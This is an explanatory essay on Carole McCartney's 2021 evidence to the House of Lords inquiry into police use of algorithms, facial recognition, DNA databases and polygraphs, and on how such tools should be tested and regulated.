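# Carole McCartney's evidence to the House of Lords "Technology rules?" inquiry

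## What was the inquiry, and what part did McCartney play in it?

Carole McCartney is a professor of law who studies how police and courts use science and technology. On 22 June 2021, when she taught at Northumbria University, she gave evidence to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament. The committee was beginning an inquiry into algorithms and other new technologies in policing and justice, and it heard her and two other academics at its first public session on the subject. It published its findings on 30 March 2022 as *Technology rules? The advent of new technologies in the justice system*.

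### The committee and its powers

The House of Lords appoints select committees of its members to investigate a subject and report back. Most Commons committees follow a single government department, while Lords committees take broader themes, as UK Parliament explains in *Select Committees*. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee was set up only in April 2021. The House had run a European Union Committee with sub-committees since the 1970s, and when Brexit ended that structure, it created new committees on wider themes, an approach set out in the House of Lords' *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees*.

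The new committee had prominent members. In the later debate on its report, recorded in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), one speaker singled out a former Home Secretary (Lord Blunkett), a former National Security Adviser (Lord Ricketts) and a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty (Baroness Chakrabarti). Baroness Hamwee, the Liberal Democrat who chaired the inquiry, admitted in the same debate that members "knew little about new technologies" when they started and that, after some tuition, they confessed themselves "terrified".

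Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, a select committee may call for people, papers and records. Witnesses normally attend by invitation. The committee issues a formal summons only as a last resort, and would report anyone who defied one to the House for apparent contempt. It may also take on outside specialists as advisers. Its report contains the text that a majority of members agree on, and dissenters cannot issue a minority report.

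Only Parliament as a whole can make law, and a committee's recommendations do not bind ministers or chief constables. When the Lords debated *Technology rules?* on 28 November 2022, the motion was only to take note of it.

A committee can expect a written reply from the government. UK Parliament states in *Lords select committees* that the government "must respond in writing to each report". In the Companion's softer wording, governments have "undertaken" to reply, within two months if possible. No statute backs this promise, and ministers often miss the date. The Leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, counted 29 committee reports since September 2024 that had not received a reply in the recommended time, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026). The government replied to *Technology rules?* on 23 June 2022, twelve weeks after publication, according to the dates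 in the committee's list of publications for *New technologies and the application of the law*.

### The course of the inquiry

The committee chose its subject in May 2021 and held two introductory sessions before it asked for written evidence. McCartney spoke at the first. For the second, on 20 July, the committee invited the head of computer science at Oxford and an ethics specialist from the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, to discuss how algorithms work (*Lords to discuss new technologies for law enforcement with experts*, 2021).

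Two days later it issued its call for written evidence, due by 5 September, and sent it to more than 300 people and organisations. It received 55 submissions and heard 20 witnesses, according to the section of its report titled *The inquiry and the Committee's work*. McCartney also contributed in writing, through the *Written expert statement on new technologies and the application of law* by Wienroth, McCartney and colleagues.

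The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee heard from the people who ran policing late in its inquiry. In November 2021 it heard two police and crime commissioners (the elected officials who oversee local forces), the chief scientific officer of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the separate forces, and a representative of the College of Policing. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, appeared in January 2022. McCartney spoke in June 2021, before any police witness, so she had no police evidence to confirm or dispute.

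The terms of the inquiry were wide. "New technologies" included machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples), advanced algorithmic tools, artificial intelligence, and devices or systems that act partly or wholly on their own. "Application of the law" covered enforcing the law, discovering, deterring, rehabilitating or punishing people who break it, and trying to predict and prevent future offences. SCL's *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), a notice for technology lawyers, gives both definitions. The committee confined its inquiry to England and Wales but welcomed evidence from elsewhere.

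The committee's report gave examples of how much this could include under the heading *The rapid deployment of new technologies*. Police bodies in the east of England had built a "bot" to run procedural checks on vetting enquiries. The Serious Fraud Office had used machine learning to sift thousands of documents before its lawyers read them, and the Home Office used an algorithm to flag possible sham marriages. The inquiry could cover both tools that sort paperwork and tools that score suspects, though they raise very different questions. In practice the committee looked mostly at policing because, as Hamwee told the Lords in the debate recorded in Hansard, "that was where the evidence led us".

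### McCartney's route to algorithms

McCartney came to the subject from forensic science. She had taught criminal law at the University of Leeds and at Bond University in Australia, and in 2005 she set up an Innocence Project at Leeds to re-examine possible wrongful convictions. Her profile on Policing Insight also lists two projects on forensic bioinformation, meaning DNA, fingerprints and similar data that police take from people and crime scenes. She was project manager for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The forensic use of bioinformation*, and later led a follow-up, the Nuffield Foundation's *The future of forensic bioinformation*. Her team on the follow-up wanted a new statutory body, independent of the police, to oversee all such data, commission research and answer directly to Parliament.

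By 2021 McCartney had spent years studying a technology that police had already adopted nationally. The UK's National DNA Database, which dates from 1995, held profiles from more than five million people when she wrote about it in *DNA databases* (2017), an article for The Conversation that Northumbria University republished. She thought the science was unproblematic in most cases, but she complained that nobody could show what the database achieved. In 2015–16 a profile from a crime scene had a 63.3 per cent chance of matching someone on the database, the highest rate until then. Yet police linked DNA to an outcome, such as a charge or a caution, in only 0.3 per cent of recorded crimes.

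That second figure understates the database's contribution because it counts every kind of offence, including many that leave no DNA to find. For homicide the figure was 8.4 per cent. But McCartney also pointed to an error that overstates the contribution: in many of the cases that did count, detectives already had a prime suspect and used the DNA to confirm what they believed. Her point was that neither number isolates what the database contributes. After two decades and large sums of public money, the evidence to settle the matter did not exist.

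McCartney's experience with DNA profiling explains much of her approach to algorithms. She had seen that a technique can be scientifically sound but of uncertain use, and that a state can collect a huge amount of sensitive data before anyone measures the benefit. Police forces were adopting algorithmic tools with less science behind them. In *Forensic data exchange* (2014), she had argued that the sharing of forensic intelligence must be viable, legitimate and acceptable if the public is to trust it, and she gave the Lords the same three tests in 2021.

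The analogy with DNA is limited. A DNA match is evidence of who left a trace at a scene, which other evidence can often check, whereas a score for how likely someone is to offend is a prediction, and police may change the outcome by acting on it. McCartney's experience prepared her better to ask how institutions adopt and supervise a technology than to explain how a particular piece of software works.

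She has since moved to Leicester Law School as a professor (University of Leicester, *Professor Carole McCartney*) and served as a commissioner on the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science. The commission's report, *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025), describes a sector close to collapse.

### The session of 22 June 2021

Eleven committee members took part in the online session, which lasted about an hour and a half and covered 24 numbered questions. The committee's notice of the meeting, also titled *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), had described the session as an introduction to the topic and the launch of an inquiry as only "likely". Hamwee told the witnesses that the committee was "now scoping that inquiry" and that their answers would help it decide what to explore; nobody expected them to audit particular tools.

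McCartney gave evidence alongside Sylvie Delacroix and Charles Raab. None of the three was a computer scientist. Delacroix, professor in law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, had been a commissioner for the Law Society's study of algorithms in the justice system two years earlier. Raab, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, had long worked on privacy and surveillance. He belonged to the Home Office's Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, but spoke for himself.

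Hamwee began by asking what technologies the witnesses saw in use, how widely and in what settings. According to the corrected transcript, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), McCartney said, "I know of snippets." She could list forensic and biometric methods, facial recognition, the Gangs Matrix and the spread of polygraphs, but she could not say what police forces were using overall, and she doubted that the committee could find anyone who could. "My answer is that I cannot answer," she said, offering this as her first point about transparency and accountability. Hamwee replied that this was why the committee had started the inquiry.

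The tools that came up that morning have little in common technically:

- Live facial recognition compares the faces that pass a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches.
- Predictive tools use past data to forecast crime. Some forecast where and when offences are likely, so that a force can plan its patrols; Delacroix thought that British police had first used these for burglary, in 2004 or 2005. Others score individuals. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool estimated how likely a person was to offend, violently or otherwise, over the next two years.
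- The Gangs Matrix was the Metropolitan Police's database of people whom it associated with gangs in London. After complaints that it included people who posed little or no risk, the Mayor of London ordered a review. Allen (2022), in the *New Law Journal*, cites press reports that the review led to the removal of about 1,000 young black men's names.
- A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing, which an examiner interprets as evidence of truth or deception. The committee later heard of its use to monitor sex offenders on parole.

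McCartney's opening complaint was that no one kept a list of the technologies the police had adopted, old or new. It therefore covered polygraphs, which are much older than machine learning, and databases of names, which need not contain any sophisticated software.

Part of the reason is that policing in England and Wales is divided among 43 territorial forces, and a chief constable in one can buy or try out a tool that the neighbouring force has never considered. McCartney imagined Nottingham choosing one technology for its own problems and Manchester choosing another, and said that she would find it "very worrying" if 43 forces settled such matters alone. Baroness Primarolo, a member of the committee, came to a similar view by the end of the inquiry, telling the Lords that most forces were working in isolation.

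Someone in government may have known more than an academic did. But Raab, who sat on a Home Office advisory group, agreed that a full answer was very hard to get, which is some evidence that nobody did. Hamwee said the committee would also want to find out how much the government and its agencies knew. By March 2022 the committee was asking for a compulsory register of algorithms, as UK Parliament announced in *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022).

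McCartney did name one attempt to map the field, a survey by Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald of data analytics in the police forces of England and Wales. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had commissioned it, according to Northumbria University's *Research by Northumbria law academic cited in House of Lords debate* (2021). Oswald was McCartney's colleague at Northumbria Law School, and soon after McCartney gave evidence, the committee made Oswald its specialist adviser. She held the post from July 2021 to March 2022, according to Northumbria University's *Professor Marion Oswald*, and so was still adviser when the report appeared. The two now work together on a research project about AI in law enforcement, which Oswald leads. Ideas in the report that resemble McCartney's evidence could therefore have reached the committee through Oswald.

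The same caution applies to the July call for evidence. The subjects listed in advance for the June session included benefits, ethics, law, trust and oversight. In UK Parliament's *Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement* (2021), the committee also asked whether advanced algorithms "produce reliable outputs, and consistently so", and how to make their purchase and use transparent. McCartney had pressed both points in June, but so had Delacroix and Raab, and it was Lord Ricketts who first asked the three of them whether the technologies worked.

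## How did she say we should judge whether a policing technology works?

Lord Ricketts asked, as a layman, whether these technologies deliver what they are designed to deliver. Delacroix replied that nobody could answer that in general. A tool sold as a predictor of crime usually learns from arrest records, because no complete record of crimes exists, so it may predict arrests well without predicting crime well. McCartney agreed that the answer depends on the tool, and explained why the information needed to answer the question was usually missing.

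McCartney told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that many forensic and biometric methods police have used for years rest on "very sketchy scientific foundations", citing a recent House of Lords report on forensic science. This would matter less if police forces measured results, but she said the data that would show whether a tool is accurate, reliable or valid "needs to be collected and analysed, and that is not happening". A reliable tool gives the same answer given the same facts, and a valid one measures what its makers say it measures, so bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid.

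Without such data, users cannot tell a good tool from a bad one. McCartney thought a failing tool that people trust is worse than one they know is useless, because they will act on its mistakes. Even DNA evidence, whose science is mostly sound, carries this risk. In her 2017 article, republished by Northumbria University, she cited research on eight cases that courts had overturned in six years over concerns about DNA evidence. She warned that police might turn to DNA too quickly and cut their detective work short. Eight is a small number, though, and the same research suggested DNA misleads less often than other kinds of evidence.

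McCartney also worried that the argument over facial recognition had narrowed to error rates, as if an accurate enough system needed no other justification. A camera that never made a mistake would still scan thousands of people whom the police had no reason to suspect. She treated proof that a tool works as necessary but not sufficient, and later placed it alongside tests of legitimacy and acceptability. Raab added that the tool should also be judged on whether it works better than cheaper or less intrusive alternatives, a comparison McCartney had left out.

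### The South Wales "trials"

McCartney's example of bad practice was South Wales Police, the national lead for testing live facial recognition. The force used it at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019 and called this a trial. She said forces that ran such trials "put the technology out into the wild and just keep an eye on it".

She did not say what a proper trial would involve, but other fields, especially medicine, have long had standards for trials. By those standards, the force would state in advance what it hoped to achieve and how it would measure success. It would compare days or places with cameras to similar ones without them, ideally deciding at random which got cameras. Testers would need to know how many people on the watchlist walked past, because otherwise they could count false alarms but not misses. They would also need enough people of each sex and ethnic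 group to compare error rates, and an agreed result that would end the project.

South Wales Police did some of this. The Home Office made its funding conditional on an independent evaluation by Cardiff University. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, counted 2,900 alerts, of which operators confirmed 144 as correct. About 95 per cent of alerts were therefore wrong, but the share of passers-by misidentified was far smaller, because the force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018 and the great majority set off no alert. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in its *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, came close to implying that the cameras misidentified almost all passers-by when it told the committee that they misidentified innocent people "up to 98% of the time".

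The share of alerts that operators confirmed rose from 3 per cent at the Champions League football final in June 2017 to 46 per cent at Six Nations rugby matches the following year. Davies and colleagues credited a new algorithm and the operators' growing familiarity with the settings, but the crowds and watchlists also differed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The figures also don't measure how many wanted people the cameras missed. The force tried to find out by putting its own officers on a watchlist, but its record-keeping became so unreliable that the evaluators left matches with those officers out of their analysis of later events.

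In the nearest thing to a controlled test, seven volunteers walked past the cameras more than 90 times, at different speeds and in various hats, scarves and glasses. The system recognised them 76 per cent of the time. The researchers had no money to test the effects of ethnicity or poor light, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions about accuracy.

McCartney's description was unfair to the evaluators, who did much more than keep an eye on things, but her criticism of the design holds. In its bid for funding, the force had promised a measurable increase in potential detections, financial savings and greater community cohesion. It could have demonstrated these only by comparing the results with policing without the cameras. Davies and colleagues thought "does the technology work?" was too simple a question for a system that depends so heavily on the people using it. They concluded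 that it could help police identify suspects, including some they probably wouldn't have found otherwise, but only with considerable investment and effort. A chief constable choosing between cameras and detectives would need to know how large that gain was. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?* welcomed the evaluation but pointed out that police had been using the technology at large gatherings without robust evidence that it was useful.

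Raab reminded the committee that a live trial also affects people who never agreed to take part. Big Brother Watch described a Metropolitan Police deployment in Romford in February 2019 where four plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old black schoolboy after a false match. They held his arms, questioned him and checked his fingerprints before letting him go ten minutes later.

### The Bridges judgment

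Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had been near the South Wales cameras twice, in a shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He sued and lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, then won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

The judges held that the force had left its officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". They also found the force's data protection assessment deficient. But Bridges lost on proportionality, because the court weighed the "actual and anticipated benefits" of the technology against a minor impact on him. The court therefore counted anticipated benefits in the force's favour, although nobody had measured them in a controlled trial.

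His remaining successful ground was the closest to McCartney's concerns. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes. The force relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. In those alerts, 34 per cent of the matches for men were correct, compared with 18 per cent for women, though many of the women's false alerts involved two faces with very generic features. About 98 per cent of the people correctly matched were white, as were 98.5 per cent of those wrongly matched.

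These figures could not support the officer's conclusion, because he knew the sex and ethnicity only of people who had set off an alert. The system had immediately deleted the data on everyone else. About three of the 208 false alerts involved someone who was not white, which would be a low rate if thousands of such people had walked past but a high one if only a few dozen had. Deleting the data protected people's privacy, but it prevented anyone from calculating the rate from the deployments, and the force had not arranged a separate test.

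NEC, the manufacturer, said that it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces but would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal said that the duty belonged to the force, which could not delegate it to a supplier. Having an officer check each alert did not fulfil the duty either, because people also misidentify faces. The judges did not allow more leeway for a trial and, if anything, thought it "all the more important" to gather such information before or during one. They noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias, but faulted the force for never trying to find out whether there was any.

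McCartney told the committee that "we should not be going to the Supreme Court" to learn whether police may use facial recognition. The case never reached that court, because South Wales Police said it would not appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police Press Summary* (2020). Her wider complaint still holds despite this error, because the judgment came more than three years after the first deployment and the judges declined to decide between the experts who disagreed about bias. The force did not announce until April 2023 that an independent evaluation of later trials had found no problem of bias or discrimination in its use of the cameras, as reported in ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023).

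### The DNA database and the choice of denominator

McCartney also wanted the committee to be realistic about what even a sound technology can achieve. She again used the DNA database as her example, saying it helps to solve around 0.3 per cent of all the crimes "we suppose happened during the year".

The success rate of a DNA database depends heavily on which crimes are counted. Suppose, as a made-up example, that DNA helps to solve 15,000 crimes in a year. That is 0.3 per cent of all recorded crimes if police recorded 5 million, but 60 per cent of the crimes that left a usable DNA profile if there were only 25,000 of those. The 0.3 per cent figure is the right one for deciding how much of the police budget to spend on DNA, while the 60 per cent figure is right for judging how well the database works when there is a profile to search.

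Official figures show a similar gap. *The effectiveness of the UK national DNA database* (Amankwaa and McCartney, 2019) reports that police detected 17,614 crimes using DNA in 2007/08, about 0.35 per cent of the 5 million or so they recorded. The match rate for crime-scene profiles, by contrast, is 63.3 per cent. Alec Jeffreys, the geneticist who invented DNA fingerprinting, also put the chance of a match at more than half in an interview, *The man behind the DNA fingerprints*. But a match is only a lead, so the share of these cases that police solve must be lower.

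McCartney's wording also blurred the difference between the crimes police record and all the crimes thought to have happened. Her 0.3 per cent is a share of recorded crimes. In 2017 police recorded 5.2 million crimes, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 10.8 million against adults alone. Measured against the survey estimate, the figure would be about 0.14 per cent.

Most of the shortfall arises before the database is involved. In 2003/04 only about 17 per cent of crimes received a proper scientific examination, and examiners got a DNA profile onto the database from just 5 per cent of the scenes they examined. Fewer than one crime in a hundred therefore produced a profile to search with, so even a perfect database could not have solved more than that.

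McCartney drew on the researchers Leary and Pease, who compared the DNA database to a good sandwich filling between slices of stale bread. For the database to help, somebody has to find a trace at the scene, detectives have to follow up the match, and prosecutors and courts have to do their part. When the government paid for a rapid expansion of the database, police added about 40,000 people a month. Yet the number of crimes detected with DNA fell in 2004/05 and did not rise significantly over the next three years. Amankwaa and McCartney explain that success depended on the number and quality of samples from crime scenes, and adding more people to the database did not improve either.

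Poor inputs limited facial recognition in South Wales too. The force also used the software to compare still pictures of unknown suspects with its custody photographs. According to figures collected by Davies and colleagues, about two thirds of the 1,524 pictures that officers submitted to the newer version were too poor for it to analyse. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, likewise argue from the two major British police trials that what the technology can do depends partly on officers' discretion.

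However, if the rest of the process can stop a good tool from working, disappointing results do not prove that the tool is bad. A force might gain more from improving its crime-scene work than from giving up DNA. The 0.3 per cent figure does not show whether the tool or the process is at fault, so it supports McCartney's demand for better data more than it supports her scepticism. *Forensic dna databasing* (Amankwaa, 2019), a doctoral thesis that McCartney co-supervised, suggested a legal requirement to produce systematic data on the database's effectiveness.

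### Why polygraphs spread

Baroness Kennedy, a barrister on the committee, asked why police were piloting lie detectors when research in other countries had found them unreliable. McCartney called their spread "frankly baffling" and "almost a symptom of austerity". She said police had to do more with less, and companies or enthusiasts persuaded them that a product would deliver quickly and cheaply. Forces thought, "Why not give it a go?", because there was no regulatory framework to stop them.

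Kotsoglou and Oswald (2025), in *Falling behind the PACE*, later used freedom of information requests to find out how far police use of the polygraph had gone. Kotsoglou is also at Northumbria, and both had criticised the polygraph before, so they were not neutral. Seven forces disclosed tests outside the schemes that Parliament had authorised. On 149 occasions over six years, they had tested people who were under investigation, suspected of an offence or charged. That is not many, but 95 per cent of the forces that replied would neither confirm nor deny holding further information. Greater Manchester Police answered nine months late, after the Information Commissioner issued an enforcement notice.

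Police documents mentioned using polygraphs in decisions about contact with children, applications to leave the sex offenders' register, and cautions given instead of prosecution. The policies kept lawyers out of the interview. Police did this even though a 2014 national police statement strongly discouraged using polygraphs in investigations.

The scientific objection to the polygraph is that no known bodily response is unique to lying. Its defenders reply that it is still useful because people disclose more when they take the test. Kotsoglou and Oswald point out that an official evaluation of compulsory testing for sex offenders concentrated on the number of disclosures rather than on whether they were true. If people disclose more because they think the machine can catch them lying, its usefulness depends on the misplaced confidence that McCartney considered most dangerous.

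Her explanation fits the police better than the probation service. Parliament deliberately chose to authorise testing of released sex offenders in 2007, before the spending cuts of the 2010s, and to extend it to domestic abuse and terrorism offenders in 2021. As she said, police forces that acted outside the statutes had no specific rules, but the study did not examine whether tight budgets or sales pitches had influenced them.

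### Should limits come first?

Baroness Primarolo asked whether Parliament should prohibit such technologies until it had a framework for regulating them. McCartney said she favoured "preventive measures" but did not specify which tools they should cover or for how long. She argued that once police can say a technique has caught a murderer, the success draws attention away from its drawbacks and the technique becomes very hard to withdraw. She mentioned forensic genealogy, which traces suspects through their relatives' family trees.

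Amankwaa and McCartney describe such a case. In 2014 police arrested a woman whose DNA closely resembled a sample from the murder of Melanie Road 30 years earlier. They then tested her father, Christopher Hampton, whose DNA matched the sample, and he received a life sentence. The database solved that murder, but one case cannot show what it achieves across millions. *Forensic DNA databases in European countries* cites a research review that also distinguishes individual successes from systematic benefits, and that found few studies with robust designs.

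McCartney said New Zealand was the only country she knew of that was "now scaling back" on DNA technologies. She had been involved in a review by its Law Commission, which only advises. The commission's November 2020 report recommended a new statute with tighter controls and independent oversight, but New Zealand's Parliament had not changed the law when she spoke. Britain had already gone further in one respect, by restricting how long police could keep the DNA profiles of people without convictions. It did this through the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that its retention of DNA was disproportionate. The database's match rate then rose, though that alone does not show that police solved more crimes with it.

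So police powers can shrink after a technology has spread, even if it takes a long court battle. Forces sometimes give up tools voluntarily too. According to Big Brother Watch, Kent Police dropped PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, after five years, and a superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show whether it reduced crime. McCartney was right that police technology is difficult to withdraw, but comparing it to a genie that will not go back into the bottle overstates the difficulty.

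The Metropolitan Police made the opposing case in its *Written evidence (NTL0031)*, dated 5 September 2021. The force argued that declaring technologies "off limits" would deny police the means to protect the public while criminals and businesses remained free to use them. It also objected to waiting for legislation on each tool, because it may not be clear early on whether a technology works well enough to justify a law, and in the meantime police might be unable to use something that could save a life. In support, it cited a 2019 survey for the Information Commissioner, in which 82 per cent of respondents found police use of live facial recognition acceptable.

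The survey is weak support, since approving of a technology in principle is different from approving of one that may not work. The force made a stronger argument when it said that a complete ban would prevent police from gathering the evidence McCartney wanted. But its own submission also supports much of what she said. The Met accepted that human rights law requires a tool to be effective enough for its purpose, then listed the obstacles to establishing whether it is: secretive suppliers, a shortage of suitable data, the cost of meaningful tests and uncertainty about what counts as reasonable checking. Even with its specialist staff, the Met found this hard, and it expected smaller forces to find it harder. If so, many forces would be deploying tools they could not properly assess.

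The two positions are closer than they sound. Parliament could permit research but bar operational use until a tool had passed independent tests, which is close to the certification the committee went on to recommend. It could also make an exception for immediate threats to life. But the Metropolitan Police pointed out that volunteers in a controlled test are "unrealistically compliant", so a tool that passed would still need a limited trial on real streets, with the comparisons and stopping rules that were missing in South Wales.

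## Who did she say should answer for these tools, and by what rules?

McCartney thought nobody in policing clearly had the authority to enforce a stopping rule. When Baroness Hallett, a former judge, asked what the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee should concentrate on, McCartney picked "responsibility". She said everyone already agreed on the need for monitoring, regulation, transparency and ethics groups, and there was plenty of guidance. Biometrics and forensic science already had regulators, Scotland was getting its own biometrics regulator, and the EU and other countries were publishing frameworks. She wanted to know who would tell a force which guidance to follow, and who would act if the force ignored it. "You can write codes of practice until the cows come home," she said, but they achieve nothing if nobody checks that the police respect them.

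McCartney, Evison and colleagues (2019) had already told a Commons committee, in *Written evidence submitted by the Science and Justice Research Interest Group*, that the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics Commissioner lacked "meaningful powers" and had too few resources. They also criticised accreditation, in which outside assessors confirm that a forensic provider is competent, as inconsistent and "superficial". In April 2021 Parliament passed an Act to give the Forensic Science Regulator legal powers, but these cover forensic science, not programs that score suspects.

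The committee later counted more than 30 bodies with some part in governing these technologies and found no clear line of responsibility among them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords* (2022). A chief constable is already legally responsible for what the force does, as Bridges' case against South Wales Police showed. But nobody in policing had the job of finding breaches before a member of the public had to go to court over them.

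### Viable, legitimate, acceptable

Baroness Kennedy asked what a regulatory framework should secure. McCartney began with integrity, which she thought would bring trust with it, and then set out three tests:

- **Viable.** Does the technology work? Is it reliable and valid, what standards apply to it, and does anyone assure its quality?
- **Legitimate.** Is it lawful? Does it comply with human rights and data protection law, is it necessary and proportionate, and do enforceable limits protect the data?
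- **Acceptable.** Will society accept it? Is it ethical and transparent, is there oversight and accountability, and is it a better use of the money than the alternatives?

She said a framework that left out any of the three would not work, which implies that excellent results on one cannot make up for failing another. She did not present the idea as original and mentioned a Scottish version, "lawful, effective, and ethical".

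A reoffending score can pass one test without passing another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force scores 1,000 people it has arrested and labels 200 of them high risk. Over the next two years, police arrest 140 of those 200 again (70 per cent) and 160 of the other 800 (20 per cent), so the score clearly contains information. It passes the first test if the force says that it predicts arrest. If the force says that it predicts offending, Delacroix's objection about arrest records applies, and nobody has yet shown that the score is valid.

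The same score could fail the second test if most of the 60 high-risk people whom police did not arrest again come from one ethnic minority, because the force may then be discriminating unlawfully. How police use the score also matters, because offering someone help with a drug problem intrudes much less than keeping them in custody. A score that is good enough for deciding whether to offer help may be nowhere near good enough for deciding whether to keep someone in custody. An accurate, lawful score could still be unacceptable to people who object to the police treating anyone according to what they might do, or who would rather spend the money on probation officers.

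The tests overlap, because judging whether an intrusion is proportionate requires knowing how well the tool works. A tool that fails on viability will therefore usually fail on legitimacy as well. McCartney placed accountability, her first priority, among several questions under the third heading, and she did not say who would apply the tests or what would count as a pass. The tests are good questions to ask before buying a tool, but a regulator would still have to turn them into standards that a police force could fail.

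### Why she would not write a checklist

Baroness Primarolo wanted a list of the main ethical concerns. McCartney mentioned discrimination, people's consent to the use of their data, and feedback loops, in which a tool sends officers to an area, they make more arrests there, and the data from those arrests leads the tool to rate the area as dangerous. But she refused to offer a general list or "toolkit". Any judgement would depend on where the data came from, what the tool was doing and why, who might benefit and who would be affected. Raab agreed with her.

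She objected to a checklist of principles that a force could adopt once and apply to everything. Her own three tests are questions that someone has to answer afresh for each tool. A fixed principle of consent, for example, would fail because a volunteer in a facial recognition test can give it, a wanted man will not, and shoppers walking past a police camera have no practical way to refuse.

She thought the same about the legal principles of necessity and proportionality, which are "questions of balance" that need evidence on each side. Her example was *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights' 2008 ruling on DNA retention. Police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of an 11-year-old boy after a court acquitted him of attempted robbery, and those of Michael Marper after prosecutors dropped a charge of harassing his partner. The government argued that keeping such records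 was necessary and proportionate because they helped fight crime, and produced figures for matches between crime scenes and people without convictions. The judges noted that the figures did not show how many of these matches had led to convictions, or how many of the convictions had depended on keeping the profiles. They ruled unanimously against the UK.

The case only partly supports McCartney. The judges accepted that the larger database had contributed somewhat to solving crime, but they objected to a power that covered everyone the police suspected, whatever their age and however minor the offence, usually with no time limit. With better data, they would have known how much society gained from the boy's profile, but not how much loss of privacy that gain justified. Evidence can show that an intrusion is unnecessary, for example because a tool does not work, but it cannot by itself prove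 that an intrusion is proportionate.

In January 2022, Computer Weekly reported, the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, told the committee that a "web of legislation" already controlled police algorithms and that courts should test their use. He said new laws could "stifle innovation" and could never prescribe for every circumstance. McCartney had made a similar point about circumstances, but she called relying on the courts "a ridiculous way to do things", slow and damaging to public trust. Courts also hear only the cases that people bring, and someone who loses a place on a rehabilitation scheme because of a score may never learn that the score existed.

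Malthouse's argument about innovation is doubtful too. In response to plans for an "AI Growth Lab" where developers could test systems under supervision, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner argued that police are uncertain and less confident about deploying new technology because there is no dedicated legal framework. If so, clear rules would help forces that want to innovate.

McCartney pointed the committee to the EU, a recent report by the Australian Human Rights Commission and work in Canada as models of regulation. She said she would name the Canadian organisation in her written evidence. Wienroth, McCartney, Ralph, Defossez and Paul made a joint written statement.

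### Is a human override enough?

Baroness Sanderson asked how much power to give automated processes, especially "black box" systems whose workings are hidden. McCartney answered that nobody should ever contemplate letting algorithms replace human decisions. People make the technology, she said, so it will sometimes be wrong, and there must be a "human override". She also wanted users to understand the tool, because they can spot a mistake only if they know what went into it, how it works and why it reached its result.

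Raab warned that officers might have an override and never use it. He described a "culture of deference to technology", in which someone faced with a result they cannot explain thinks, "who am I to question the results of a scientific process?" He wanted training that taught people to challenge results. Delacroix thought designers could help. Doctors had made clear they were uncomfortable relying on machine learning unless they could question the system and give it feedback, and she said police tools should let both officers and members of the public do the same.

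Later evidence suggests Raab was right to worry. Computer Weekly's *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training* reports that senior police officers and staff told the committee that forces lacked the resources to scrutinise new tools properly and that users received very little training. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) records the committee's conclusion that users in many cases failed to engage meaningfully with the systems' output.

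Incentives probably matter as much as training. An officer who disregards a high-risk score and releases a man who then kills someone will face harder questions than one who followed the score and detained a harmless person. Unless senior officers will defend reasonable decisions to overrule a tool, most officers will do what is safer for themselves. Overruling can also make matters worse, since an officer may reject an accurate score out of prejudice. A force would need to record each override and what happened afterwards to learn whether its officers were correcting the tool's errors or adding their own.

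McCartney also set too high a standard for understanding these tools. She said people can trust an output only if they know how the system reached it. Yet officers rely on breathalysers without being able to explain the sensor, because the government approves each model and technicians calibrate the machines. An officer with a risk score mostly needs to know how often it is wrong, and for what kinds of people or cases. Good testing can establish that even for a system nobody can fully explain. Her case for validation is therefore stronger than her case for making every user an expert, though a person challenging a decision in court would still need reasons as well as an error rate.

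### Public consent and the West Midlands board

Lord Dholakia raised the British tradition of policing by consent, which holds that police power depends on the community's approval. This differs from an individual's consent to the use of their data. McCartney argued for protecting the community's consent on practical grounds, because the public solve most crimes by telling the police what they saw or heard. A force that used technology instead of getting to know its communities could lose the information it most depends on.

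McCartney wanted a way to find out what people would accept before a technology came into use. Many organisations were already asking the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had recently held a citizens' inquiry, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it. But she asked of the findings, "Who is receiving those?", because nobody had the job of acting on them.

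Raab also said that public opinion may conflict with what is ethical. He doubted that surveys were very useful and preferred citizens' juries, where people have time to deliberate. Lord Dholakia then said that most people from minority groups wanted to opt out of facial recognition. A survey showing broad support, like the one the Metropolitan Police later cited, does not resolve their objection, because a large majority can approve of a technology whose mistakes mainly affect other people. McCartney's third test is whether a tool is acceptable to society, but it does not specify whose refusal should count.

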